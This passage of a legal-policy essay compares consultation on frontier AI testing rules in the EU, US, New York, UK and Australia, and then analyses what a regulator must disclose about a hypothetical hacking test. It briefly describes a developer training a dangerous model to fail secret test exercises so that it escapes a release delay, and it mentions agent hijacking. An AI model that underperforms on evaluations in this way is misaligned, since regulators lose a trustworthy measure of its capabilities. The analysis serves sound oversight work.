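The time allowed was the weakest part of the consultation. Participants had 14 days for the first draft, which was 36 pages long and full of questions. They had 27 days for the second, including Christmas and New Year. They had 19 days for the third, less than the four weeks that the Commission's Better Regulation guidelines normally allow for draft implementing acts, although the guidelines set no period for the code. Familiarity with the earlier drafts helped, but the third had a new structure. Many civil society groups relied on one or two people to follow the whole process. An English judge who had accepted the charities' evidence in *Clifford* would probably have taken these groups' evidence seriously.

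The statutory deadline explains some of the hurry, but the final code appeared 69 days after that deadline and 102 days after comments on the third draft closed. Nobody could have been sure in March that the work would take so long. By May, the chairs knew they were late and could have opened the new text to comment for a week or two. Instead, participants first saw many of the last changes when the Commission published the finished code.

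It is harder to judge whether the chairs gave the comments conscientious consideration. They had three weeks for 354 submissions before they published the second draft. They admitted that they had concentrated on clarifications and that some passages might be unchanged only because they had not got to them yet. Participants therefore knew to repeat unanswered points in the next round, and the chairs then spent nearly eight weeks on the 336 submissions about the second draft. Their written explanations are good evidence that they read and weighed at least the main arguments about outside assessment. The three drafts can't show how the chairs treated the last round of comments, which mattered most because no further draft followed.

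Satisfaction with the final code is weak evidence of whether the process was fair. Marcelin and Apraxine report that technology companies were divided over the final version. Some said it went beyond the Act, while others welcomed the changes. Civil society groups acknowledged improvements but remained dissatisfied. A fair process could produce the same reactions, because the two sides wanted incompatible things.

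### Use since August 2026, and revision

The Commission's first binding requests for information, in August 2026, covered independent external evaluations, the subject participants had disagreed on in every round. A signatory can point to the procedure in the code, whereas a non-signatory such as Meta has to justify its own approach. The requests do not yet show how strictly the Commission will interpret the exemption for similar models.

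A dispute about energy reporting suggests that mistakes in the code will be hard to correct. A member of the European Parliament complained that the code in some circumstances excuses providers from keeping information on energy use that the Act requires. The Commission answered that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate and could not amend it. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 and asked the Commission to explain this position (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, 2026; Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*, 2026).

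In the Commission's view, anyone who finds a fault has to wait for a revision. The chairs wrote in the third draft that the AI Office and the Board would review the code regularly and that the AI Office could encourage updates as the technology changed. An update would apply to a signatory only after that company signed it. Article 56 also provides for revision, but it sets no comment period and does not say who must be consulted. If the benchmarks used to compare models became too easy, so that a dangerous new model scored no higher than an older one, the AI Office could consult only the developers on how to repair the exemption.

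## The record of consultations in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia

The EU code's drafters finished a text and explained many of their changes. American, British and Australian officials have left fewer complete records because some of their consultations ended without a rule and others have not yet opened.

### The Commerce Department's reporting proposal

On 9 September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring frontier AI developers and the operators of the largest computing clusters to report to the government. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), they would have had to disclose their development activities, cybersecurity measures and red-teaming results, including results from tests of whether a model could assist in a cyberattack or make it easier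 for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The proposal did not prescribe any test or set a passing score.

The Bureau, which also administers export controls, relied on the Defense Production Act. It took comments for 30 days after the proposal appeared in the Federal Register, until 11 October 2024. This is the shortest comment period the Act normally allows.

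Before the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments, President Biden had already decided that AI developers would have to report to the government. The Bureau's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) cites his executive order of 30 October 2023, which told the Department of Commerce to collect the reports and set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The Bureau could still change the threshold and asked for views on it, on how often companies should notify it, and on how it should collect and store sensitive information. The proposed rule covered only reports of the tests a developer had chosen to run, so a hospital that wanted the government to require particular tests would have been asking for a different rule.

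The Bureau explained that the government needed, for national defence, to understand the capabilities and security of advanced systems. It had run a pilot survey of companies earlier that year, but its announcement did not describe the results. If the Bureau had relied on those results in a final rule, commenters could have argued under *Portland Cement* that they were entitled to see them, although it is unclear whether that doctrine applies to regulations made under the Defense Production Act.

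The point became moot when President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day in office in January 2025, before the Bureau had issued a final rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* refers to the order as "now-repealed". The Act remained in force, so the department kept its legal power to require reports but lost the instruction to use it. American agencies answer comments when they issue the final rule, so the people who commented on this proposal never received an answer.

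### How NIST consults on voluntary documents

Since then, NIST has run most federal consultation on testing frontier models. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models and writes voluntary guidelines. Later in 2026, the government renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

CAISI began the year by asking for information, without a draft for people to comment on. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) appeared on 8 January and allowed 60 days for responses, to 9 March. An AI agent is a model connected to software tools that let it act, for example by changing files or sending messages. NIST asked 24 questions about how attackers might hijack agents, how developers could prevent this and how to measure an agent's security. It marked nine as priorities for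 respondents with little time, which must have helped small organisations more than large ones.

In English legal terms this was an issues paper. NIST had proposed nothing, so under *Eveleigh* the four requirements would not have applied, and almost every choice was open. NIST did not want comments on the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks, a subject of direct interest to anyone writing a hacking test. But it did ask which disclosures could create new vulnerabilities if they became mandatory or public, a question that would be useful to any rule-maker.

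NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* says the replies would inform CAISI's own research and evaluations as well as future voluntary guidelines. A security firm's reply might therefore change how the government tests agents even if no draft followed, and a developer who disagreed might have no further opportunity to comment.

The draft advice on benchmarks, AI 800-2, gave commenters much more to respond to. Its main audience is technical staff. NIST asked which of the practices were established and which were only emerging, what the draft had left out, and whether anything in it was wrong. These questions are good for finding technical mistakes, but a hospital manager could have answered few of them. NIST did encourage people who use evaluation reports to comment.

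The draft also drew on CAISI's experience of evaluating frontier models with leading American AI organisations. Those organisations know a great deal about how evaluations go wrong, so it was reasonable to learn from them. But it means some developers had probably influenced the draft before the public saw it, much as industry had in the air-pollution study by Wagner and colleagues.

NIST did not plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2. Some commenters published their own:

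- The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the attempt to make evaluations valid and reproducible. The Electronic Privacy Information Center was one of the 18 civil society organisations behind it. As EPIC (2026) explains, they wanted NIST to make civil rights principles explicit requirements and encourage benchmarks for particular fields, such as housing and lending.
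- Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) came from researchers who offered their recent findings on the reliability of AI agents.

NIST could act on the Princeton comment fairly easily, for example by adding a practice on measuring or reporting reliability. The coalition's first request is harder to accept as written because a voluntary document can't impose requirements, but NIST could recommend that evaluators check for discrimination. The request for new benchmarks may be out of scope, because the document covers how to choose and run existing ones.

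NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026, so nobody can yet say which of these requests succeeded. Once it does, outsiders will be able to compare the draft and final texts only with the comments that commenters chose to publish. If a developer privately asked NIST to drop a recommendation and NIST did so, readers would see the change but not the request. They could try to obtain emails sent to NIST, which it warned may be subject to public disclosure.

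In the summer, NIST released a more general draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), or AI 200-2, which sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design assessments of their own AI systems. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The comment period ran for 60 days, from 7 August to 6 October. NIST invited people to challenge its definitions and suggest parts to remove, so the draft was still at a formative stage. It also told commenters that staff might use AI to summarise or analyse their replies. That was candid, but a commenter who had found one serious flaw would also want to know whether a person would read the whole reply.

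### Drafts for standards committees, and a draft on dangerous help

NIST also consults on "Zero Drafts", documents that it prepares with public comments and then submits to a standards body as the basis for a voluntary standard. CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation* (2026) describes one such draft, a set of templates for documenting datasets and models. NIST took comments on it until 16 September 2026, and organisations could also hold their own listening sessions and send in what they heard.

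NIST sought comments on an outline for another Zero Draft, on testing, before it had written the text. NIST (2025) promised to consider comments received by 12 September 2025 for the first public draft and later ones for subsequent versions. The public could therefore comment before anyone had wording to defend, whereas by the enquiry stage at ISO, experts have usually already negotiated the text. The disadvantage is that the committee receiving the draft can rewrite it, so people who persuaded NIST to include a clause would then have to persuade the committee to keep it.

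NIST's newest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is also its closest to a dangerous-capability test. NIST published it on 24 November 2026, and the public has until 22 February 2027 to comment. This 90-day comment period is the longest of any of these consultations, although it includes the Christmas and New Year holidays. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term the Trump administration now uses for advanced AI. Uplift is the extra help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows or could do. For example, evaluators might give a laboratory task to two groups of novices, let only one group use the model and compare the results.

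NIST has been inconsistent about whether it publishes the comments it receives. It said it would post every relevant reply on agent security online without redaction, and it made the comments on the testing outline part of the public record. It planned not to publish comments on AI 800-2, and said only that it might release those on AI 200-2. There are reasonable arguments for either policy. A developer is unlikely to describe a weakness in its own model if competitors and attackers can read the description, and NIST advised respondents on agent security to leave out confidential information. But if the comments stay private, nobody outside NIST can correct a developer's false claim about what testing costs.

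### Testing agreements with developers

While NIST asked the public about testing methods, CAISI negotiated directly with developers over access to their models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that let government evaluators test models before and after release. CAISI built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to match instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the White House's AI Action Plan. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that evaluators could see what the models could do. Some testing can take place in classified settings.

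Notice and comment does not apply to an agreement with a company, because it is not a regulation. Parts of these agreements also have to be private, since a developer won't hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards removed if the details are likely to leak. But CAISI could consult the public on other terms, such as how long evaluators should have before a release or what it should publish afterwards, without revealing anything about a particular model.

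The same division between private and public matters arises with the tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the data company Scale AI developed with CAISI. The questions concern knowledge that could help someone make either a useful or a harmful substance. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly. The best model answered about 67 per cent correctly. Models often answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

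Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the company kept the questions from the models because models learn widely distributed tests and then score misleadingly well. That is a good reason not to publish 600 questions for comment, but it doesn't explain why the public should have no say in the benchmark's purpose, or in whether a model should lose marks for answering a question it has itself identified as risky. If an agency used DualChem scores to decide which models needed safeguards, it would be relying on choices that Scale and CAISI had made together months or years earlier.

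### The FRONTIER Act and its three rules

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, would restore notice and comment for frontier AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) traces the bill to a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. They later split the draft into separate bills, and the part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act.

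The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security with what the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls "narrow" authority to make rules. Three of the rules would have 180-day clocks:

- minimum requirements for the frameworks in which large developers explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risk;
- the licensing and supervision of independent verification organisations, private bodies that would assess the very largest developers;
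- criteria for deciding when a developer has changed a model or a framework enough to trigger further duties.

The first rule could greatly affect testing. A framework must cover the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk and its assessment methods, so the Under Secretary might, for instance, require developers to test for hacking ability with repeated attempts. Commenters could dispute the number of attempts, and the agency would have to answer their significant points.

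Congress would settle other questions in the bill, before anyone could comment on the agency's rules. The bill uses the same computation threshold as New York's Act and defines catastrophic risk in much the same way. It also fixes the size of company that owes each set of duties. A "very large" developer, for example, is one with gross revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI-related development spending, measured over the previous 36 months. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If a researcher proved that a smaller model was just as dangerous, the agency could decline to raise the threshold, but extending the duties to that model's developer would probably require another Act.

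Under the bill, verification organisations would judge whether a very large developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, defined as one where the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. An assessor would have to decide, for example, how much weight to give faster drug research against a small chance of a disabled hospital network. Ordinary people have the strongest claim to be heard on how to make such comparisons, yet the bill is least clear about them. None of the three required rules expressly covers them. The licensing rule might, but otherwise private assessors would make the comparisons without public comment.

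The timetable would also be tight. If the 180-day deadline applies to the final rules, and the agency allows the customary 60 days for comments, it has 120 days left to write the proposals and to read and answer the comments. It would have to do this for three rules at once, in an office that doesn't yet exist. Agencies have often missed such deadlines, and a new office would be under pressure to answer comments before it had understood them.

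On 17 September 2026 the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, and thought that Congress could combine the pieces of the original draft into a single bill eligible for a floor vote in December. Saxena quotes him calling the process "frustratingly slow". The Senate would still have to agree, and any bill that has not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The time limits for the three rules will start to run only if the bill becomes law.

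The bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. This provision was drafted with the laws of California, New York and Illinois in mind. If Congress passed the bill, people who had missed their chance to comment in New York would have to try again at the federal level.

### New York's rules, portal and guidance

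In New York, the governor and the legislature settled the largest questions between themselves. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that she had already agreed with legislators on changes that brought the Act closer to California's law. Those changes set the thresholds for computation and revenue before any agency could consult on them.

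The Act lets the state's Department of Financial Services make rules "as needed" to implement it, a broad power that the California agency responsible for a similar law does not have. According to the law firm Wiley Rein (2026), the rules may add reporting or publication requirements, such as what a developer must disclose after a serious incident, so the details of reporting are still open. The department's power to require a particular hacking test is less certain, because the Act lets each large developer define its own thresholds and a rule is supposed to implement that choice rather than replace it.

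NIST's voluntary documents may have more effect in New York than their legal status suggests. A large developer must explain in its published framework how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, and the state can penalise it for not following that framework. If the framework says the developer will follow AI 800-2, New York can enforce NIST's voluntary advice against that company. Anyone who wanted to change that advice had to write to NIST by 31 March 2026.

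DIGIT, the new office responsible for the Act, has begun work without a regulation. It opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, 52 days later. The department also used guidance to set the 30-day deadline for quarterly risk summaries. DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any rule for comment by early December. State law normally requires a comment period of at least 60 days, so even a rule proposed on the day the portal opened could not have been ready when the Act took effect.

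The department was probably entitled to set the quarterly deadline without consulting. The Act already requires a summary every three months, and a company may agree another schedule with the office in writing, so the guidance mostly just sets the dates. The guidance would look more like a rule if officials refused every request for a different schedule. A short consultation could still have been useful. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) advises developers to confirm which reporting period applies to them, and a developer might well ask whether it owes a summary by 30 January 2027 for the last quarter of 2026, when the Act was not yet in force.

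A larger decision, how to judge developers' frameworks, may be made outside the department. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has set up a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the frameworks. If the centre's reviewers develop a scoring scheme and DIGIT relies on it in practice, developers could face unpublished pass marks like those that the Office for Students used against the Bloomsbury Institute. A New York court would not apply the English judgment, but the department could avoid a similar dispute by publishing the scheme for comment first.

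### A British consultation that has not opened

The British government consulted for 12 weeks in 2023 on a white paper that proposed regulating AI mainly through existing regulators. After the change of government in July 2024, ministers promised in the King's Speech, which sets out planned legislation, to seek requirements for the developers of the most powerful models. They have since announced several times that they would consult on an AI bill, but they have not published a consultation.

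Formally, every choice about a British frontier law is still open, including which models it should cover, whether it should require tests and who should run them. Companies that meet ministers regularly can make their case between the announcement and the consultation document, while a hospital or a small charity usually has to wait for the document. The longer the gap lasts, the more likely officials are to have formed their preferences from what those companies told them. English law would allow this, provided ministers remained willing to change their minds once the consultation opened.

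The promise to consult is also hard to enforce. It might give people a legitimate expectation that ministers will consult before they decide, but it doesn't oblige ministers to decide anything. Judges are very reluctant to interfere with the government's choice of when to introduce a bill in Parliament.

The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, may produce a detailed text first. Around 1 December 2026 it announced a plan to publish proposed international standards. The institute is not a regulator and could not make these standards binding by itself, but other governments and standards committees could use them as a starting point, as NIST intends for its Zero Drafts.

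If the institute agrees the main methods with other governments and the developers it works with before it publishes those standards, calling them "proposed" won't make them easy to change. If it invites comments at home, it would be safer to follow the four requirements, since *Eveleigh* left open whether they apply to a voluntary consultation. It would also be safer to say which methods it had considered and rejected.

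### Australia's second attempt

On 5 September 2024 the Australian government published a paper proposing ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including a duty to test models, and asked how they should apply to general-purpose models. People had until 4 October to respond, a little over four weeks. The paper set out three ways to legislate, ranging from changing existing laws to passing a new Act covering the whole economy. The proposals were still at a formative stage, since the government had a preferred set of duties but had left open how to impose them. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government chose to rely mainly on existing laws instead.

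On 10 November 2026 the government announced new plans for frontier AI and left the details to consultation. Announcing plans before consulting on the details is lawful in most systems, and it gives consultees something definite to respond to. But it also limits what they can change. If ministers have publicly committed to a requirement and consult only on how it should work, it is too late for consultees to oppose the requirement itself.

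The government would also be unwise to rely on the answers from 2024, which concerned a broad category of high-risk uses and the models of two years ago. A respondent who wrote about software for screening job applicants may have said nothing about hacking. An English court would probably see the new plans as a different proposal.

### Time, reasons and responses compared

| Instrument | Days allowed | Reasons given | Published response |
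|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce reporting proposal (2024) | 30 | National defence and an executive order | None, because no final rule followed |
| NIST request on agent security | 60 | The risks, with no proposed answer | None known; comments to be posted |
| NIST AI 800-2, benchmarks | 60 | Few consistent practices exist | None known; no plan to publish comments |
| NIST documentation templates | Closed 16 September 2026 | Clearer and more comparable records | A revised draft will go to a standards body |
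| NIST AI 200-2, general method | 60 | AI uses vary too much for one fixed test | None known; comments may be released |
| NIST draft on uplift | 90 | Consistent practice in measuring uplift | Open until 22 February 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act rules | None proposed yet | Would accompany each proposal | Agency would have to answer significant comments |
| New York quarterly deadline | No known comment period | Implements a duty in the Act | None known |
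| UK AI bill | Not opened | No document published | None |
| Australian guardrails paper (2024) | 29 | Gaps in existing law, with three options | Later plan took a different course |

The American comment periods are nearly the reverse of what the legal stakes would suggest. The federal proposal that would have bound developers allowed 30 days, while the latest draft of voluntary advice allows 90. The sample is small, and the executive order had put the Commerce Department under time pressure that NIST did not face. Developers facing penalties can also find the staff to reply within a month. But 30 days would have been hard for people with no model to report on, and their comments could do the most good on a binding rule.

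NIST gives people longer to comment, but they have no right to a response. Of the American consultations held so far, only the Commerce proposal carried a statutory duty to publish written responses to comments with the final regulation. Commerce never issued that regulation, so in practice the duty lapsed.

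## What must be disclosed when a model test is proposed as a rule

Suppose a regulator publishes a draft rule requiring developers to test each frontier model on 100 hacking exercises, run on an isolated network, before releasing it. If the model completes 60 or more, the developer must delay the release until it has added safeguards that the regulator accepts.

The rule is invented, but people have proposed similar ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have regulators decide whether to authorise a potentially high-risk model based on independent tests. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published their own plans. Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests, while OpenAI's would require a government evaluation that could not block a release (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

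### What a consultee needs to know

A developer, a security firm and a hospital would look for different faults in the draft. Between them they would need at least this information:

| Information | Questions it lets a consultee ask |
|---|---|
| The harm the test stands for | Is the regulator worried about disabled hospitals, stolen data or both? |
| How the score relates to that harm | Why would a model that completes 60 exercises be able to disable a real network? |
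| Error rates | How often does the test flag harmless models or miss dangerous ones? |
| Test conditions | How many attempts does the model get, with which tools, and are its safeguards switched on? |
| Cost | What does a test cost, and what does a needless delay cost? |
| Rejected alternatives | Why 60 exercises and not 40, or one attempt and not fifty? |

The regulator would probably find it hardest to explain how the score relates to harm. A model that solves 60 prepared exercises may still fail in an attack on a hospital whose staff notice the intrusion, and a criminal who needs help with a single step may get it from a model that solves only 40.

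*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) lists further details that companies should disclose when they use benchmark scores to show compliance. These details include how the questions vary in difficulty, whether anyone has checked for leaks into training data, the credentials and pay of the people who wrote the hardest questions, and the date of the last substantial update. A regulator proposing a test could publish the same details. It could also adapt an existing format such as STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations (cited in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026).

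### Two thresholds compared

Error rates are the clearest example of why disclosing a test's threshold is not enough. A model counts as dangerous here if, once released with its ordinary safeguards, it would let an unskilled attacker disable a hospital's network. The test's sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of other models that it flags.

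Suppose that with a threshold of 60 exercises, the sensitivity is 70 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 40 raises the sensitivity to 90 per cent and the false-alarm rate to 20 per cent. If 10 per cent of models are dangerous, 1,000 releases include 100 dangerous models and 900 harmless ones. With a threshold of 60, the rule delays 70 of the dangerous models (100 × 0.70) and 45 of the harmless ones (900 × 0.05), and the other 30 dangerous models pass. A real regulator would see far fewer than 1,000 frontier models, but the round number avoids fractions.

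| Share of models that are dangerous | Threshold | Dangerous models delayed | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 70 | 30 | 45 |
| 10% | 40 | 90 | 10 | 180 |
| 2% | 60 | 14 | 6 | 49 |
| 2% | 40 | 18 | 2 | 196 |

If one model in ten is dangerous, the lower threshold stops 20 more dangerous models and delays 135 more harmless ones, a ratio of 6.75 needless delays for each extra dangerous model stopped. If one in fifty is dangerous, the ratio rises to 36.75. In general, if *p* is the share of models that are dangerous, the ratio is 0.15(1 − *p*) ÷ (0.20*p*), because lowering the threshold adds 15 percentage points to the false-alarm rate and 20 to the sensitivity.

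Someone who thinks that releasing one dangerous model is as bad as delaying 20 harmless ones should therefore prefer the lower threshold in the first case and the higher one in the second. Hospital managers can have a considered view of that trade-off without knowing anything about hacking. But if the draft gives only the threshold, they can't tell which case they are in, or even that there is a trade-off. The rule would read the same whether the test missed 3 per cent of dangerous models or 60 per cent.

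The regulator may itself have only a rough idea of the test's error rates. To estimate sensitivity, it needs models that other evidence, such as a trial in which novices used them, has already shown to be dangerous, and there may be only a handful. If the test flagged seven out of ten such models, the estimate would be 70 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 35 to 93 per cent. Between 7 and 65 of every 100 dangerous models could therefore pass. The regulator should publish the number of models behind each estimate, because a consultee who reads only "70 per cent" would think the estimate much more precise than it is.

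### Reasons for keeping the test secret

Developers train models on huge collections of text, so test questions that a regulator publishes can end up in the training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models. It also cites a 2026 study in which leaked questions inflated scores, and the effect was greater when the leak or the model was larger.

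Publishing the exercises could increase both kinds of error under the example rule. A harmless model that had memorised the solutions might score above 60 and face a delay. Because developers want a low score under this rule, unlike on an ordinary benchmark, one could also train a dangerous model to refuse or fail those exercises, and the model would avoid the delay.

Keeping the exercises from the public would not solve this problem if the developer ran the test on its own computers, as the draft allows, because the developer would still see them. Trask and colleagues point out that even an outside tester who uses the developer's online interface sends the developer every question in readable form. The developer can promise not to record the questions, but the tester has to trust that promise.

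The second reason for secrecy is that some content could help an attacker. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists security among the values that people often see as conflicting with transparency, but says that general details of a risk can be public without undermining security, especially if other models have already demonstrated the risk. Most of what a consultee needs can therefore be disclosed, because an attacker learns little from the threshold, the number of attempts or the error rates. But a worked solution that exploits an unrepaired fault could help an attacker, and in a test about biological weapons even a question might reveal which step is difficult.

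Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. A trial result may reveal how capable an unreleased model is, or how easily a user can get around its safeguards. But a developer can use this argument to justify withholding a great deal. Under OpenAI's plan, developers would publish reports with "appropriate redactions" for security, trade secrets and proprietary information, and Khan objects that these categories could cover almost anything. She recommends that somebody other than the developer settle disputes about redactions, and that the regulator receive a complete copy in confidence.

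Developers already tend to share test results more readily than what others need to check them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework at 90 per cent for sharing results with relevant parties but 50 per cent for replication by outsiders. The developer promised to publish key materials without sensitive details, but did not require anyone else to repeat its tests.

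For the example rule, the regulator could answer much of the commercial objection by publishing combined results. Reporting that the test flagged 5 per cent of harmless models would not put anyone's secrets at risk, unless the sample was so small that competitors could guess whose models were in it.

### Eisai and American Radio Relay League applied to the test

The argument for showing consultees everything, including the exercises, starts with *Eisai*, the English case about the drug-appraisal spreadsheet. According to Casemine's summary of the judgment, *Eisai Ltd v. National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence*, NICE argued that checking the model's quality was its own duty, not the consultees'. The Court of Appeal answered that consultees had to be able to test the model's reliability themselves. NICE also said that disclosure would add two or three months. LAG's *R (Eisai Ltd)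 v NICE* quotes Lord Justice Richards's reply that courts should be "very slow" to let administrative considerations of this kind prevent disclosure that fairness otherwise requires. A security firm could similarly argue that it cannot judge a hacking test without running it.

But NICE could keep using its spreadsheet after every drug company had a copy, whereas a regulator that released its test questions might have to write new ones. *Eisai* is therefore a stronger precedent for disclosing the trial results and scoring method than for disclosing the questions.

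The High Court's *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health & Clinical Excellence* (2009) is closer to the problem of developers' confidential data. NICE had assessed an osteoporosis drug with a model that depended on equations for predicting fractures. John Kanis owned the equations and had supplied them in confidence to the university researcher who built the model. NICE could not release even a redacted version of the model, because readers could have worked out the equations from its results.

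Mr Justice Holman held that *Eisai* did not require disclosure in every case, and that NICE could not simply break its promise of confidentiality. But a body in NICE's position should not normally make such a promise. It may do so in exceptional cases, if the material is important enough and it has tried hard to get permission to disclose it. It should then keep the promise as narrow as possible and must still take all reasonable steps to get permission. NICE had not done this. Kanis had offered to meet its chief executive to discuss terms, but the meeting never took place. Holman suggested that NICE could have proposed confidentiality undertakings from named people at each consultee. The 2010 appeal in *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* was about trial data, so the Court of Appeal did not disturb this reasoning.

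Before accepting a developer's trial results for the example rule, a regulator should therefore negotiate which parts it can disclose. If it promises to keep all the results secret, it may later have to choose between breaking that promise and consulting people who can't see the main evidence.

The American argument for disclosure comes from the D.C. Circuit's *American Radio Relay League, Incorporated v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008), which concerned redacted studies of power-line broadband. The judges would not let an agency rely on a study while hiding parts that might contain "contrary evidence, inconvenient qualifications, or relevant explanations" of its methods. Sumner, chief executive of the League, which won the case, later wrote in *it seems to us now we know* that the FCC's own technical staff had concluded that the planned protection for radios in vehicles was insufficient,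 and that the FCC was wrong about how quickly the interference weakened with distance. If a regulator's staff had similar doubts about how hacking scores relate to real attacks, consultees would most need to read the passages recording those doubts.

However, the court called its ruling narrow and noted that the FCC had not suggested that disclosure would affect any other confidential interest. A regulator protecting the exercises would have such an interest. A challenger must also show that it was harmed, but it need only show that it had something useful to say about the missing material.

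In *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2023), the D.C. Circuit held that protecting victims' privacy did not justify withholding the incident reports behind a safety rule. The Commission had in effect banned cords on custom-made blinds because children could strangle themselves. It relied on 209 deaths and near misses, but could not tell whether the blind was custom-made in 123 of them. It withheld the reports during the consultation, and the court said the Commission could have removed the sensitive details instead. The court struck down the rule on this and two other grounds. By the same reasoning, an unrepaired fault revealed by one exercise would not justify withholding the results of all 100.

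### Four ways to disclose part of a test

The simplest compromise is to publish the method and a few sample exercises and keep the rest secret. *The Benchmark Ceiling* supports this division, because it would apply transparency mainly to procedures, credentials and checks on validity, and not necessarily to the questions in use. How much the samples reveal depends on who picks them and whether anyone recognises a faulty exercise. If the regulator picks them, it can choose its best. If an outsider draws ten of 100 exercises at random, the samples will include at least one faulty exercise about 90 per cent of the time if 20 of the 100 are faulty, but only about 42 per cent of the time if five are.

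*LLM Olympiad* (2026) adds that developers may tune their models too closely to the kind of task in a public set, even when a separate set stays private. It also warns that closed benchmarks make it harder for outsiders to tell why a score changed.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes using each secret set once, on all eligible models at the same time, and then possibly releasing it for research. Before the test, the people who set it would publish a hash of the questions and answers, which is a short code computed from their text that would change if anyone altered them. The hash would show that nobody had swapped the exercises after seeing a developer's results, but not that the exercises were good. The plan would also fit the example rule poorly, because developers release models at different times. The regulator would need new exercises for each release, and if they were harder than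 the last set, a score of 60 would be harder to reach.

The regulator might give the full exercises and trial results to five vetted security specialists, who would publish their conclusions without the sensitive details. They could find faults that a sample would miss. But other consultees would have to trust the choice of specialists and could not check their reasoning. Specialists who work for developers may also be easier to find than those who don't. The regulator could reduce these problems by publishing the specialists' recent contracts and letting consultees submit questions for them to answer. A hospital could then ask whether any exercise involved the kind of old equipment it uses.

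Confidentiality undertakings let consultees study the material themselves, and the regulator can set conditions on how they use it. NICE, for example, requires anyone who comments on an executable economic model to describe each change in enough detail for NICE to repeat it, and accepts results from an altered model only if they test the model's reliability. With a hacking test, an undertaking can stop a developer's engineer from passing on the exercises, but she may still remember them when she trains the next model. Consultees who sign may also be unable to explain their strongest objection in public, so nobody else can support or correct it.

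Requiring people to sign undertakings before they can see the evidence carries an extra legal risk in the United States, where anyone may comment on a proposed regulation. In the window-blinds case, the D.C. Circuit objected that the agency had given its incident summaries to only one party, and only during the lawsuit. An agency that relied on undertakings would need a good reason for showing less to people who hadn't signed.

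Independent replication means that someone else reruns the test and compares the results. Until recently, either the tester had to reveal its questions or the developer had to hand over its model. Trask and colleagues tested a way to avoid both, using a secure enclave, which is hardware that encrypts data in memory so that even the computer's operator can't read it. The tester and developer first check a signed record of the software inside the enclave. Each then uploads its secret material, the software runs only code that both have approved, and the tester receives overall scores.

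The pilot tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark, using an enclave on Google's own cloud service. The method assumes that the cloud provider and chip maker do not collude, so the benchmark's owners were trusting a company that also owned the model. A regulator could choose a different cloud provider. The example rule would still pose a harder engineering problem, because a model attempting a hacking exercise needs software tools and a network to attack as well as a list of prompts.

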